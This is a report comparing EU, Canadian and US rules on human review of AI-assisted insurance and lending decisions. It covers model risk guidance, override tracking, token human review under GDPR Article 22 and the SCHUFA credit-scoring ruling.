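# Human oversight of AI decisions at insurers and banks: the EU AI Act, Canada's OSFI guidelines and US model risk guidance

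## The three frameworks, whom they bind and what human review means

Insurers and banks use software to help decide who gets cover or credit, what it costs, and which policyholders' claims to pay. When the software recommends refusing a claim, the claimant will want to know whether a person at the insurer must look at the file, and how closely.

Which rules apply depends on where the claimant lives and on the kind of insurance, but three sets usually come up. The European Union's AI Act is a law on AI across many industries. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal supervisor of banks and insurers, publishes guidelines on how those firms should manage their risks. In the United States, the federal bank regulators publish guidance on model risk, the risk that a wrong or misused model will harm an institution.

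None of the three frameworks clearly guarantees a claimant that a person will review the decision. The AI Act comes closest because it requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but those duties apply only to listed uses. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not name the handling of private insurance claims. The Canadian and American documents deal with the soundness of models, and neither sets out an expectation that a person will review individual decisions.

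### Two labels to correct

OSFI's *Guideline E-23* covers models in general, including AI models. Lists of AI rules for Canadian insurers sometimes mistakenly include guideline B-15, *Climate Risk Management* (2025). B-15 is about the risks that extreme weather and the move to a low-carbon economy pose to financial institutions, and it discusses models only as tools for measuring those risks.

The American label, SR 11-7, is out of date. It refers to a Federal Reserve supervisory letter of April 2011, which banks treated as the standard reference on model risk for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), makes clear that SR 11-7 no longer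 applies, so a policy manual that still cites it is relying on superseded guidance.

The three frameworks also differ in legal force. Firms that break the AI Act can be penalised. E-23 sets out what OSFI expects of the firms it supervises. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is the weakest. In it, the regulators say that the guidance sets no enforceable standard and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. Their start dates also differ. An amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses to December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

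| | EU AI Act | OSFI Guideline E-23 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | European Parliament and Council | OSFI | Federal Reserve, Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation |
| Law or guidance | Law | Supervisory guideline | Guidance without enforceable standards |
| Who it covers | Providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers, who use them | All federally regulated financial institutions | Banking organisations, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
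| Does it cover insurers? | Yes, for listed uses | Yes, if federally regulated | No |
| Start of duties | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses | 1 May 2027 | In effect for banks since 17 April 2026 |

As of December 2026, the oversight duties that matter most to insurers have not yet taken effect. The US guidance is the only one of the three documents already fully in effect, but it does not cover insurers and creates no enforceable duty for anyone. Canadian insurers have the nearest deadline. The 2017 version of OSFI's *Guideline E-23* applied only to deposit-taking institutions such as banks, but OSFI confirmed in the letter accompanying the new version that it also covers insurers. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) wrote in July that banks and insurers had less than a year before they must be able to show how their AI reaches decisions.

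States are the main regulators of American insurers. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, holds that existing insurance law applies in the same way whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision. State law therefore covers claim decisions that SR 26-2 does not. In Europe, data protection law similarly covers decisions outside the AI Act's list.

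### Where insurers use AI

An insurer makes several kinds of decision about the same customer, and it can use AI in each. Underwriting is the decision whether to cover someone, on what terms and at what price. Pricing, the part of underwriting that sets the premium, often uses statistical models that long predate the current interest in AI. When a customer makes a claim, triage software may send it to fast payment if it is simple, to a human claims handler if it is complicated, or to investigators if it is suspicious. Other software estimates how much the insurer owes, or recommends paying or denying the claim. Fraud models flag claims with unusual patterns, such as duplicate bills or a clinic charging for treatment it never gave.

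In health insurance, a doctor or patient must get the insurer's approval before certain treatments, a step called prior authorisation. It is part of utilisation management, in which insurers check whether care is necessary and suits the patient's condition. A refusal at this stage can do more harm than a refusal to pay a bill, because the patient may go without the treatment. In this report, adverse decisions include refusals of prior authorisation and any other refusal, reduction or worsening of cover or payment.

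The best public figures on the use of AI in these steps come from American health insurance. In a survey that 16 states ran between November 2024 and January 2025, NAIC (2025) found that 84% of 93 health insurers were using AI or machine learning. The share rises to 92% if it includes insurers that planned to use it or to explore using it, according to the memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. On that wider count, earlier surveys found 88% for car insurers, 70% for home insurers and 58% for life insurers. These figures are not directly comparable, because the regulators counted generalised linear models, a standard actuarial technique, as AI in the health and life surveys but not in the car and home surveys.

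How health insurers use AI matters more than the headline share that use it. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 68% of insurers use or are exploring AI for prior authorisation approvals in individual major medical plans, which is 52 companies in the counts that Humphreys reports. Only 9 companies reported AI for denials in those plans. Fraud work shows a similar split, with 38 companies reporting AI that detects possibly fraudulent claims and refers them onward, and 29 reporting automatic decisions on claims that raise no suspicion of fraud.

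Software that only approves requests can still influence refusals, even though most of these insurers seem not to let it refuse requests itself. If it approves the easy requests and passes on the rest, the human reviewer sees only files that the software did not approve, and may reasonably start to read that as a bad sign about the patient. Whether this happens depends on what the reviewer sees on the screen and how the insurer has trained them, and a count of companies doesn't measure either.

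European figures are newer but cover only generative AI. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance and pensions authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the reported uses, 64% were back-office tools, such as those that extract data from medical reports or assist underwriters. Of the insurers, 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* counts only 84 agentic systems, which carry out several steps on their own, among the 957 uses in the survey, and most of them were at an early stage. Insurers expected wider adoption in claims, underwriting and fraud detection within three to five years.

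Canada's official figures are older. The *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report*, by OSFI and the country's financial consumer agency (FCAC), draws on a questionnaire from December 2023. About 30% of federally regulated institutions, a group that includes both banks and insurers, used AI in 2019 and about 50% in 2023, and the two agencies expected 70% by 2026. Among insurers alone, roughly a quarter named underwriting or claims management as a top use. A more recent figure comes from the rating agency Moody's, which found that two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations by October 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *AI now mainstream at North American insurers*).

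### Four things called human oversight

Insurers and their regulators nearly always say that people remain in charge of AI decisions. EIOPA credited European insurers with "strong human oversight", and NAIC described human oversight as part of the AI-driven decisions of American health insurers. "Human oversight" can mean at least four different arrangements, and which one the insurer means would matter a good deal to a claimant.

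Suppose a health insurer's software recommends refusing prior authorisation for a knee operation. In a case review, a nurse or doctor working for the insurer reads the medical records before any refusal goes out and can approve the operation. Most people picture this when they hear that a human is involved. It is also the only one of the four arrangements that can stop an individual mistaken refusal before it reaches the patient.

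Review on appeal starts after the refusal, when the patient objects and someone at the insurer or an outside body looks at the file again. An appeal can be thorough, perhaps more so than the original decision, because the patient can add evidence and explain what the software missed. But it helps only those who appeal, and it comes after a delay. People in the industry treat review of clinical recommendations and review of appeals as separate matters. Insurance Business' *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* describes a survey of health plans in which 72% of payers thought clinical recommendations should always have human review, however capable the AI, while 60% thought so of appeals. Those are opinions about what ought to happen, and a plan that holds them may not have the staff to act on them.

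Monitoring covers the system as a whole rather than individual patients' cases. Staff track the software's results over thousands of requests, looking for problems such as a jump in refusals or a gradual loss of accuracy as treatments change and the model's data age. They can have the model corrected or switched off, but the correction may come months too late for the patient with the bad knee.

In independent checking, specialists who did not build the model test whether it works as expected and is fit for its use. Model risk managers call this validation, and they usually do it before the model is first used and repeat it later. American bank regulators associate it with "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. Validators may read sample files, but only to assess the model.

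Case review does a different job from model validation and monitoring, so neither can replace the other. Suppose a model handles 10,000 requests a year and gets 2% of them wrong. A validator might reasonably conclude that it does better than the insurer's staff and approve it, but 200 results would still be wrong, and validation and monitoring won't correct them unless somebody reopens the files. A careful case reviewer who sees thirty files a day is unlikely to notice that the model refuses people from one district slightly more often than their medical records justify, because that pattern shows only in the totals.

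E-23 and SR 26-2 focus on monitoring and independent checking because of how their issuers define model risk. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies define it as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, while OSFI defines it as the risk of adverse financial impact, including damage to an institution's reputation. A wrongly refused claim saves the insurer money, at least until the claimant sues, complains to a regulator or goes to the press. OSFI does list customer impacts among the factors an institution may weigh when rating a model's risk, but a high rating leads to closer scrutiny of the model and does not give the claimant a right to a reviewer.

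Participants in a Canadian industry forum that OSFI co-sponsored recommended human oversight for high-impact decisions. OSFI's *FIFAI II* includes this recommendation but cautions that the report should not be read as regulatory guidance. The AI Act goes further than either model risk document because the people who oversee a listed system must be able to set its output aside. This requirement is close to case review, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will review every case.

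### Automation bias and ceremonial review

A promise to open every file would not determine how closely the reviewer looks at each one. Failing to open a file and failing to examine it closely are separate problems that need different remedies.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect even a capable reviewer with plenty of time. For example, if the software has been right all week and its recommendation is at the top of the screen, a reviewer may read the medical notes looking for reasons to agree.

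Ceremonial review is a fault in how the review is arranged. It is case review in name only, because the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the result, or has all of these and never uses them. A reviewer with 400 files to check in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. One who sees a score without the records behind it has nothing to check it against. A clerk without medical training cannot judge whether a knee needs surgery. A doctor who needs a manager's consent for every override (a decision to set aside the software's output) will soon request only those that seem worth the effort. Training these four reviewers against automation bias would not give them the time, information, skill or authority they lack.

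From outside, both faults look much like a system that works well. Imagine that the software recommends 1,000 refusals and the reviewer confirms 990 of them. If 990 of the recommendations were correct and the reviewer caught the other ten, the review worked as it should. If only 900 were correct, the reviewer confirmed at least 90 wrongful refusals. The agreement rate in the insurer's log is 99% in both cases, and nobody can tell them apart without an independent way of knowing which refusals were right.

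## 2011 to 2026: US bank guidance, from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

US bank regulators were writing about staff who overrule models by 1997. That year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sent them guidance on credit scores, the statistical ratings that lenders use to predict whether an applicant will repay. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) lists "excessive overrides" among bad practices. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued guidance on every stage of a model's life, which the Federal Reserve circulated as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), says the guidance applies to all banking organisations it supervises, with allowance for their size and complexity. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

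### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and the OCC defined a model broadly in 2011, as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates. Even a method that ran entirely on expert judgment counted if its output was a number. The agencies said harm could come from a model that was wrong or from a sound model that a bank used for the wrong purpose. In 1997, the OCC had given an example of such misuse, in which a lender used a model meant for business loans under $250,000 to score applicants for $1 million loans.

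Development came first, starting with a clear statement of what the model was for. The bank was also to write down the theory behind the model and check that the data suited both that theory and the bank's own customers. Developers then had to test the model, including with extreme inputs, to find the conditions under which it stopped working.

Validators were to be people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval. They were to assess whether the design made sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. For a model that predicts loan defaults, this comparison means checking predicted defaults against real ones, preferably over a period whose data the developers had not used to build the model. The regulators wanted banks to review each model at least once a year.

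Under the guidance's governance provisions, the board and senior management set the framework, and each model had an owner who was responsible for its use. Separate control staff could restrict that use, and internal auditors checked whether everyone was following the policy. The bank also had to keep an inventory of its models, with the names of the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validations.

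### Effective challenge and its three conditions

The regulators called "effective challenge" a guiding principle for managing model risk. They used the term to mean expert criticism that can get a model changed, and wrote that it depended on incentives, competence and influence.

People who built a model, or whose pay depends on it, have an incentive not to find fault with it. Banks could improve incentives by separating the challengers from the developers, rewarding critical work and encouraging staff to question decisions. Competence meant technical knowledge, modelling skill and some familiarity with the business that used the model. Influence came from explicit authority, standing within the bank and the backing of senior managers. A validator who lacked influence could write an excellent report that nobody acted on.

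The Federal Reserve and the OCC suggested that a bank could demonstrate its validators' influence by "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation had led it to change a model or how it used one. They also wanted validators' independence judged by actions and outcomes rather than reporting lines. Checking what reviewers have changed in the past is a good way to detect review that is only a formality. But the regulators applied this test to the people who validate models, not to the loan officers or claims handlers who see individual files.

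The regulators expected less from the people who use a model every day. They warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may believe a model is safe because its results look favourable to the bank. The same reasoning applies to insurance, where staff may have little reason to complain about a model's wrongful refusals because these save the insurer money.

### Overrides as evidence about the model

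The Federal Reserve and the OCC observed in 2011 that users of virtually any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output based on their own expertise. They took such overrides as a sign that the model had limitations or was in some respect not performing as intended. They expected banks to document overrides, examine the reasons for them and track the outcomes. They said a model often needed revision or redevelopment if its override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved on its results.

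The OCC had already explained how to calculate override rates in 1997. Lenders that use scores usually set a cutoff and approve applicants above it. The high-side override rate is the percentage of applicants above the cutoff whom the bank refuses, and the low-side rate is the percentage of applicants below it whom the bank approves. The OCC also told banks to sort overrides by reason, such as bank policy, information the model did not have, or a loan officer's "gut feeling".

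Suppose a bank scores 1,000 applicants and sets its cutoff at 200. Of the 600 who score above 200, loan officers refuse 30, so the high-side rate is 5%. Of the 400 who score below, they approve 60, a low-side rate of 15%. The bank then has to wait, because a borrower's quality may take up to two years to become apparent. After two years its figures might look like this:

| Decision | Applicants | Seriously behind on payments |
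|---|---|---|
| Approved, score above 200 | 570 | 57 (10%) |
| Approved despite a low score, because of large deposits at the bank | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Approved despite a low score, on the officer's intuition | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Refused despite a high score | 30 | Unknown |
| Refused, score below 200 | 340 | Unknown |

As a group, the 60 low-side overrides did slightly worse than ordinary loans, with eight borrowers (13%) seriously behind, but results differed by the reason for the override. Applicants with large deposits repaid better than those the model had passed, so the bank should consider adding deposits to the model. Loans approved on intuition did much worse, and the OCC advised banks to phase out overrides they could not show to be effective. These groups are too small to settle either point, so a real bank would want data on more loans before acting.

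This method's weakness is the "unknown" rows. The 30 people whom officers refused despite good scores never had a loan, so the bank will not find out whether they would have repaid. Mistaken approvals eventually appear in the lender's figures as losses, but mistaken refusals do not. Insurers have the same problem with claims. An audit may find a claim that the insurer should not have paid, but a wrongly refused claimant who gives up looks the same as one who was rightly refused.

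A bank can also make its override rate look lower by leaving some files out of the count. In 1997 the OCC described lenders that sent every applicant scoring between 190 and 210 to an analyst, then excluded those files from their override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and told banks to measure overrides against the upper score, in this case 210. It also wanted banks to evaluate the analysts' decisions within that range, which would help show how well the scorecard rated marginal applicants.

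A very low override rate suggests to a model risk manager that the model works, but it could equally mean that staff approve its scores without really checking them. The 2011 guidance's passage on overrides covers high override rates and overrides that outperform the model, so a bank whose officers agreed with every score had nothing to explain.

### People who challenge the model, not the decision

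Neither regulator asked banks in 2011 to have a person examine each application. They assumed that users would sometimes depart from a model's output and wanted banks to learn from those cases, but they did not tell banks to let users do this. A bank could automatically refuse every low-scoring applicant and still follow SR 11-7 closely, as long as skilled, independent staff tested the model and could get it changed.

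In 1997, the OCC had said that a bank could use a score as one factor among several or as the sole basis for a credit decision. If the bank relied on the score alone, regular validation became "particularly critical". The OCC therefore expected banks to check the model more closely when people no longer made the individual decisions.

Fair lending law gave banks another reason to limit human discretion. The OCC reasoned that when a score alone decides, applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so giving them different results is not unequal treatment. But loan officers who can override the score may do so more readily for some groups than for others. OCC examiners therefore planned to compare people who got loans through overrides with applicants from legally protected groups who had similar scores but got no loan. Case review can correct a model's mistake, but it can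 also let a reviewer's prejudice into a decision that the model would have made evenly, so adding a person does not always protect the customer.

### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, is a little over half as long as the guidance it replaced. It defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. A lender's rule to refuse anyone with a bankruptcy in the past year may therefore not count as a model, even if it turns away many people, but a score that estimates each applicant's chance of default still does. Some fixed rules probably fell outside the 2011 definition too, since they produce no estimate, but the regulators had not said so explicitly.

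How closely a bank should check a model now depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is why the bank uses the model, and the agencies' examples of higher-risk uses include meeting regulatory requirements and managing financial risk. If a bank judges a model immaterial in both exposure and purpose, it may need to do little more than list the model and watch for changes. The 2011 guidance also considered materiality but did not define it this way.

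Neither half of the formula includes harm to customers. A model that sets terms for a few hundred small loans could be immaterial to a large bank but very important to the borrowers. The definition of model risk has also narrowed. In 2011 the regulators listed financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as possible results of model risk, so an embarrassing pattern of unfair loan refusals could count even if it had not yet cost the bank any money. The 2026 definition covers only adverse financial consequences. The Federal Reserve had already announced in June 2025 that reputational risk would no longer be part of its bank examinations.

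The new guidance also affects fewer banks in practice. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies to every institution that the FDIC supervises, but the agencies generally leave banks below the $30 billion threshold to their own risk management, unless their models are unusually widespread or complex or their business goes beyond traditional community banking. The OCC had already begun to loosen its approach in 2025, when it told community banks that they did not need to validate their models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

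SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge but words it slightly differently. Competence and influence remain, but independence replaces incentives. The new guidance drops the 2011 advice on using pay and workplace culture to encourage criticism. It also drops the review at least once a year, since banks may now set the timing of validation to suit the model. These changes could spare a bank some pointless work on a stable, low-risk model, but they also make it harder for an outsider to identify a missed step.

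Missing a step in the guidance also matters less than it did. In 2011 the regulators told all banks to make sure their policies were consistent with "supervisory expectations". Under SR 26-2, non-compliance alone brings no criticism, so examiners must show more than that to act.

SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and other agencies, no longer mentions overrides. It does mention "overlays" as one response to a model that has stopped performing as expected. An overlay usually adjusts a model's results across a group of cases, for instance by raising every predicted loss by a tenth, whereas an override is one person's disagreement with the model about one case. The agencies still value feedback from users, and a bank can still keep an override log. But on the day SR 26-2 was issued, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which contained the formulas for high-side and low-side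 override rates. This is a loss for anyone judging human oversight, because an override log is the most direct record of how often staff change a model's decisions.

### Generative and agentic AI

The most disputed part of SR 26-2 is a footnote that excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI from the guidance. In it, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies when a bank uses machine learning to turn an applicant's financial history into a default score, but not when the bank asks a language model to read the same applicant's file and recommend a decision.

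Many lenders will want to combine generative AI with conventional models. A language model might summarise an applicant's documents for a loan officer who also sees a conventional score. SR 26-2 would then cover the score but not the summary, even if the officer relied mainly on the summary. The agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools the guidance excludes, so a bank is still expected to manage generative AI but decides for itself what good management is.

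In April, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not seem to have issued it as of early December 2026.

By June, regulators had already begun to ask about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, six people told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

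On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC says the framework is mainly useful for generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already deals with the rest. It also discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI, and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the content.

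The framework comes closer to case review than either letter. One of its sixteen components covers "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" controls. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that human-in-the-loop generally means someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, which is case review. Human-on-the-loop means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to step in. Banks may choose between them according to the possible consequences, how easily they could reverse an action, how much the system does by itself and how many cases it handles.

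The OCC's approach to risk also differs from the materiality formula in SR 26-2. A bank may classify a system by what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has given it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. SR 26-2 might exclude that agent for two reasons: it follows fixed rules, and it is agentic AI.

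None of this binds banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the framework creates no supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Still, a lender whose language model recommends refusing loans would be wise to prepare for an examiner to ask whether anyone reviews those recommendations before the lender acts on them.

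### The case for and against the lighter guidance

ABA Banking Journal (2026) quotes Rob Nichols, president of the banks' trade association, welcoming the revision as "necessary, practical and actionable". He pointed out that regulators often judge banks' use of AI under this guidance, and that the old version predated important technical developments, including generative AI. There is also a good argument for proportionality, because a small bank with a handful of simple models gains little from procedures that suit a bank with hundreds, and examiners who insist on annual paperwork may distract staff from the models that could do damage.

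Nichols's point about generative AI is harder to follow because the new guidance doesn't cover the technology. The omission spares banks from putting language models through tests meant for statistical estimates, but it also leaves them without the update that the age of the old guidance seemed to call for.

Critics focus on this gap. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic systems, for themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general have taken the matter to Congress and want it to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a broader complaint from the Senate Banking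 Committee's top Democrat, who warns that recent policies making it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks could obstruct the oversight needed as AI risks grow.

Others think detailed rules would not help much. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, writes that regulators have signalled that generative and agentic AI are moving too fast for definitive guidance, but that banks still have to face the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have usable tools. The OCC's November framework supports that view to some extent, since it adapts familiar controls to new systems and the OCC expects to update it regularly.

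The speed of change is a fair reason not to prescribe particular tests for language models, but a weaker reason to omit guidance on whether staff can disagree with them. Staff need the incentives, competence and influence to challenge a system however it produces its output, and banks can still record overrides and check how they turned out. The agencies could have kept those expectations for every kind of AI and left the technical tests for later. The guidance has been in force for less than eight months, so it is too early to know whether banks' practices have weakened.

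### Why neither letter governs insurers

Bank regulators wrote both letters for the institutions they supervise. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC defined "banks" as national banks, state banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, bank holding companies and other institutions for which one of them was the primary supervisor. Relying on models does not by itself bring an insurance company, which answers mainly to state regulators, under that definition.

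If an insurance group's parent company was a bank holding company, SR 11-7 applied to the parent. The regulators did not explain how far the guidance applied to models that an insurance subsidiary used for underwriting or claims, and their examples come from lending, trading and bank capital. An insurer outside such a group can still adopt the methods of SR 11-7 or SR 26-2 as its own policy.

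## 2016 to 2026: European data protection law and the test for token human involvement

The American bank regulators never required a person to take part in decisions about individual customers, but the European Union does, with exceptions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU adopted in April 2016 and has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The article has no list of covered uses like the AI Act's, so it can apply to a refused car or home insurance claim as well as to a refused loan.

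### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU explained that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has an effect of that kind.

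Article 22 can apply even when the software is simple. The most detailed official guidance is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities wrote together and revised in February 2018. It gives the example of a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence. By the same reasoning, a rule that rejects every claim filed after a deadline could fall under Article 22, even though American bank regulators might not count such a rule as a model.

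A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, including their rights under a contract. Refusing a claim seems to qualify, since the policy may entitle the customer to the money. Refusing to insure a new applicant changes no existing contract, so it would qualify only if its effect were "similarly significant". The Working Party suggests that decisions on eligibility for credit or access to health services could meet that standard. A refusal of health cover probably would too, but a slightly higher premium for travel insurance probably would not. Prices can qualify if they are high enough to effectively shut someone out.

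The wording of Article 22 does not limit it to adverse decisions, so an insurer that pays simple claims automatically may also need to fit within one of the exceptions. Customers whose claims are paid are unlikely to complain, however.

The Working Party read Article 22 as a general prohibition that protects customers whether or not they object, although the word "right" might suggest that they must object first. The Court of Justice agreed with the Working Party in 2023. This matters for claimants, who often cannot tell from a refusal letter whether a person or a program made the decision.

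### The exceptions, and the stricter rule for health data

An organisation may leave a significant decision to software only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person affected, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

The Working Party interpreted "necessary" strictly in the contract exception, which seems the most natural exception for insurers. Automation is not necessary if an organisation could reach the same goal by effective means that intrude less on privacy. The Working Party did accept that the volume of work can make routine human involvement impractical, and gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. An insurer with 50,000 storm claims in a week could make a similar argument, though this would be much harder if it had only 50 claims a week and enough staff to read them.

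Fraud detection may come under the second exception. The GDPR's preamble includes fraud monitoring and prevention among the purposes for which a law could authorise automated decisions. But the insurer needs a law that authorises them and protects the people concerned, because its own interest in catching fraud is not enough.

Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the customer can contest the decision, put their side of the case and demand that a person step in. The Court of Justice held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights.

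This is review on appeal rather than case review before the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, makes the same distinction between human intervention in individual cases and oversight built into the decision process. It also quotes European guidance under which the reviewer should make a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything the customer adds. If an insurer's software refused a claim because it misread a photograph, the claimant could send a clearer photograph and expect the reviewer to consider it.

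The rule is stricter for health data. As well as one of the three exceptions, the insurer needs either the person's explicit consent to the use of that data or a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains specific safeguards.

| Ground for an automated decision | Most personal data | Health data |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a contract | Allowed | Only with explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest |
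| Authorised by EU or national law | Allowed if the law includes safeguards | Only with explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest |
| Explicit consent | Allowed | Allowed if the consent covers health data |

A car insurer might therefore justify automatic decisions on windscreen claims by pointing to the contract, but a health insurer could not justify automatic refusals of knee operations in the same way. Consent may not justify them either. The GDPR requires people to give consent freely, and a patient who must agree before the insurer will consider the operation has little freedom to say no.

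### The test for a token reviewer

An insurer can avoid these restrictions by having a person take a real part in each decision, because the decision then does not rest "solely" on automated processing. The insurer then needs no exception under Article 22 and owes the customer no second human review under that article, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. This gives insurers a good reason to involve a person but little reason to give that person time or authority.

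The Working Party of EU data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's profiles to people without actually influencing the result.

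These criteria rule out reviewers who lack authority, skill or information. The authorities did not mention time, but a rushed reviewer could hardly consider everything in a long medical record, so an impossible workload should also fail the test.

How much influence counts as "actual" is less clear. The Working Party set no minimum rate of overrides, and probably could not have set a sensible one, since few overrides may only mean that the software is accurate. Its example of real involvement is a person who reviews the software's recommendation and considers other factors before making the final decision. That suggests an insurer should be able to show what else its reviewers considered, as well as how often they disagreed with the recommendation.

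The timing of the human review also matters. The authorities want organisations to record how much humans are involved, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, a written analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data. If software immediately rejects 300 of 1,000 claims and sends the other 700 to claims handlers, no person has taken part in the 300 refusals, however carefully the handlers work.

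If an insurer's human review fails this test, its decisions count as automated and are unlawful unless an exception covers them. An insurer that believed its review was sufficient may never have arranged for an exception to apply. A health insurer, for example, might find that it had made thousands of automated decisions without the explicit consent it needed.

The guidelines are advisory, so a court could interpret Article 22 differently. But the EU's highest court agreed with the authorities that the article is a prohibition.

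### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks and other businesses with scores estimating how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong.

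SCHUFA told OQ her score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores. It refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

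On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation. No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so the remaining question was whether it significantly affected the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges concluded that a score on which a lender "draws strongly" significantly affects the applicant, even though the lender sends the refusal.

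They were also concerned about a gap in the law. People subject to an automated decision may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information. The bank might have to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and so could not explain it to OQ.

Under the ruling, a scoring company in SCHUFA's position needs one of the exceptions. German law regulated scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the law was sufficient, because it covered the use of scores and not their creation.

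According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, whether a score was a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions were met, and the judges relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. The ruling may therefore not apply where lenders treat a score as one factor among several.

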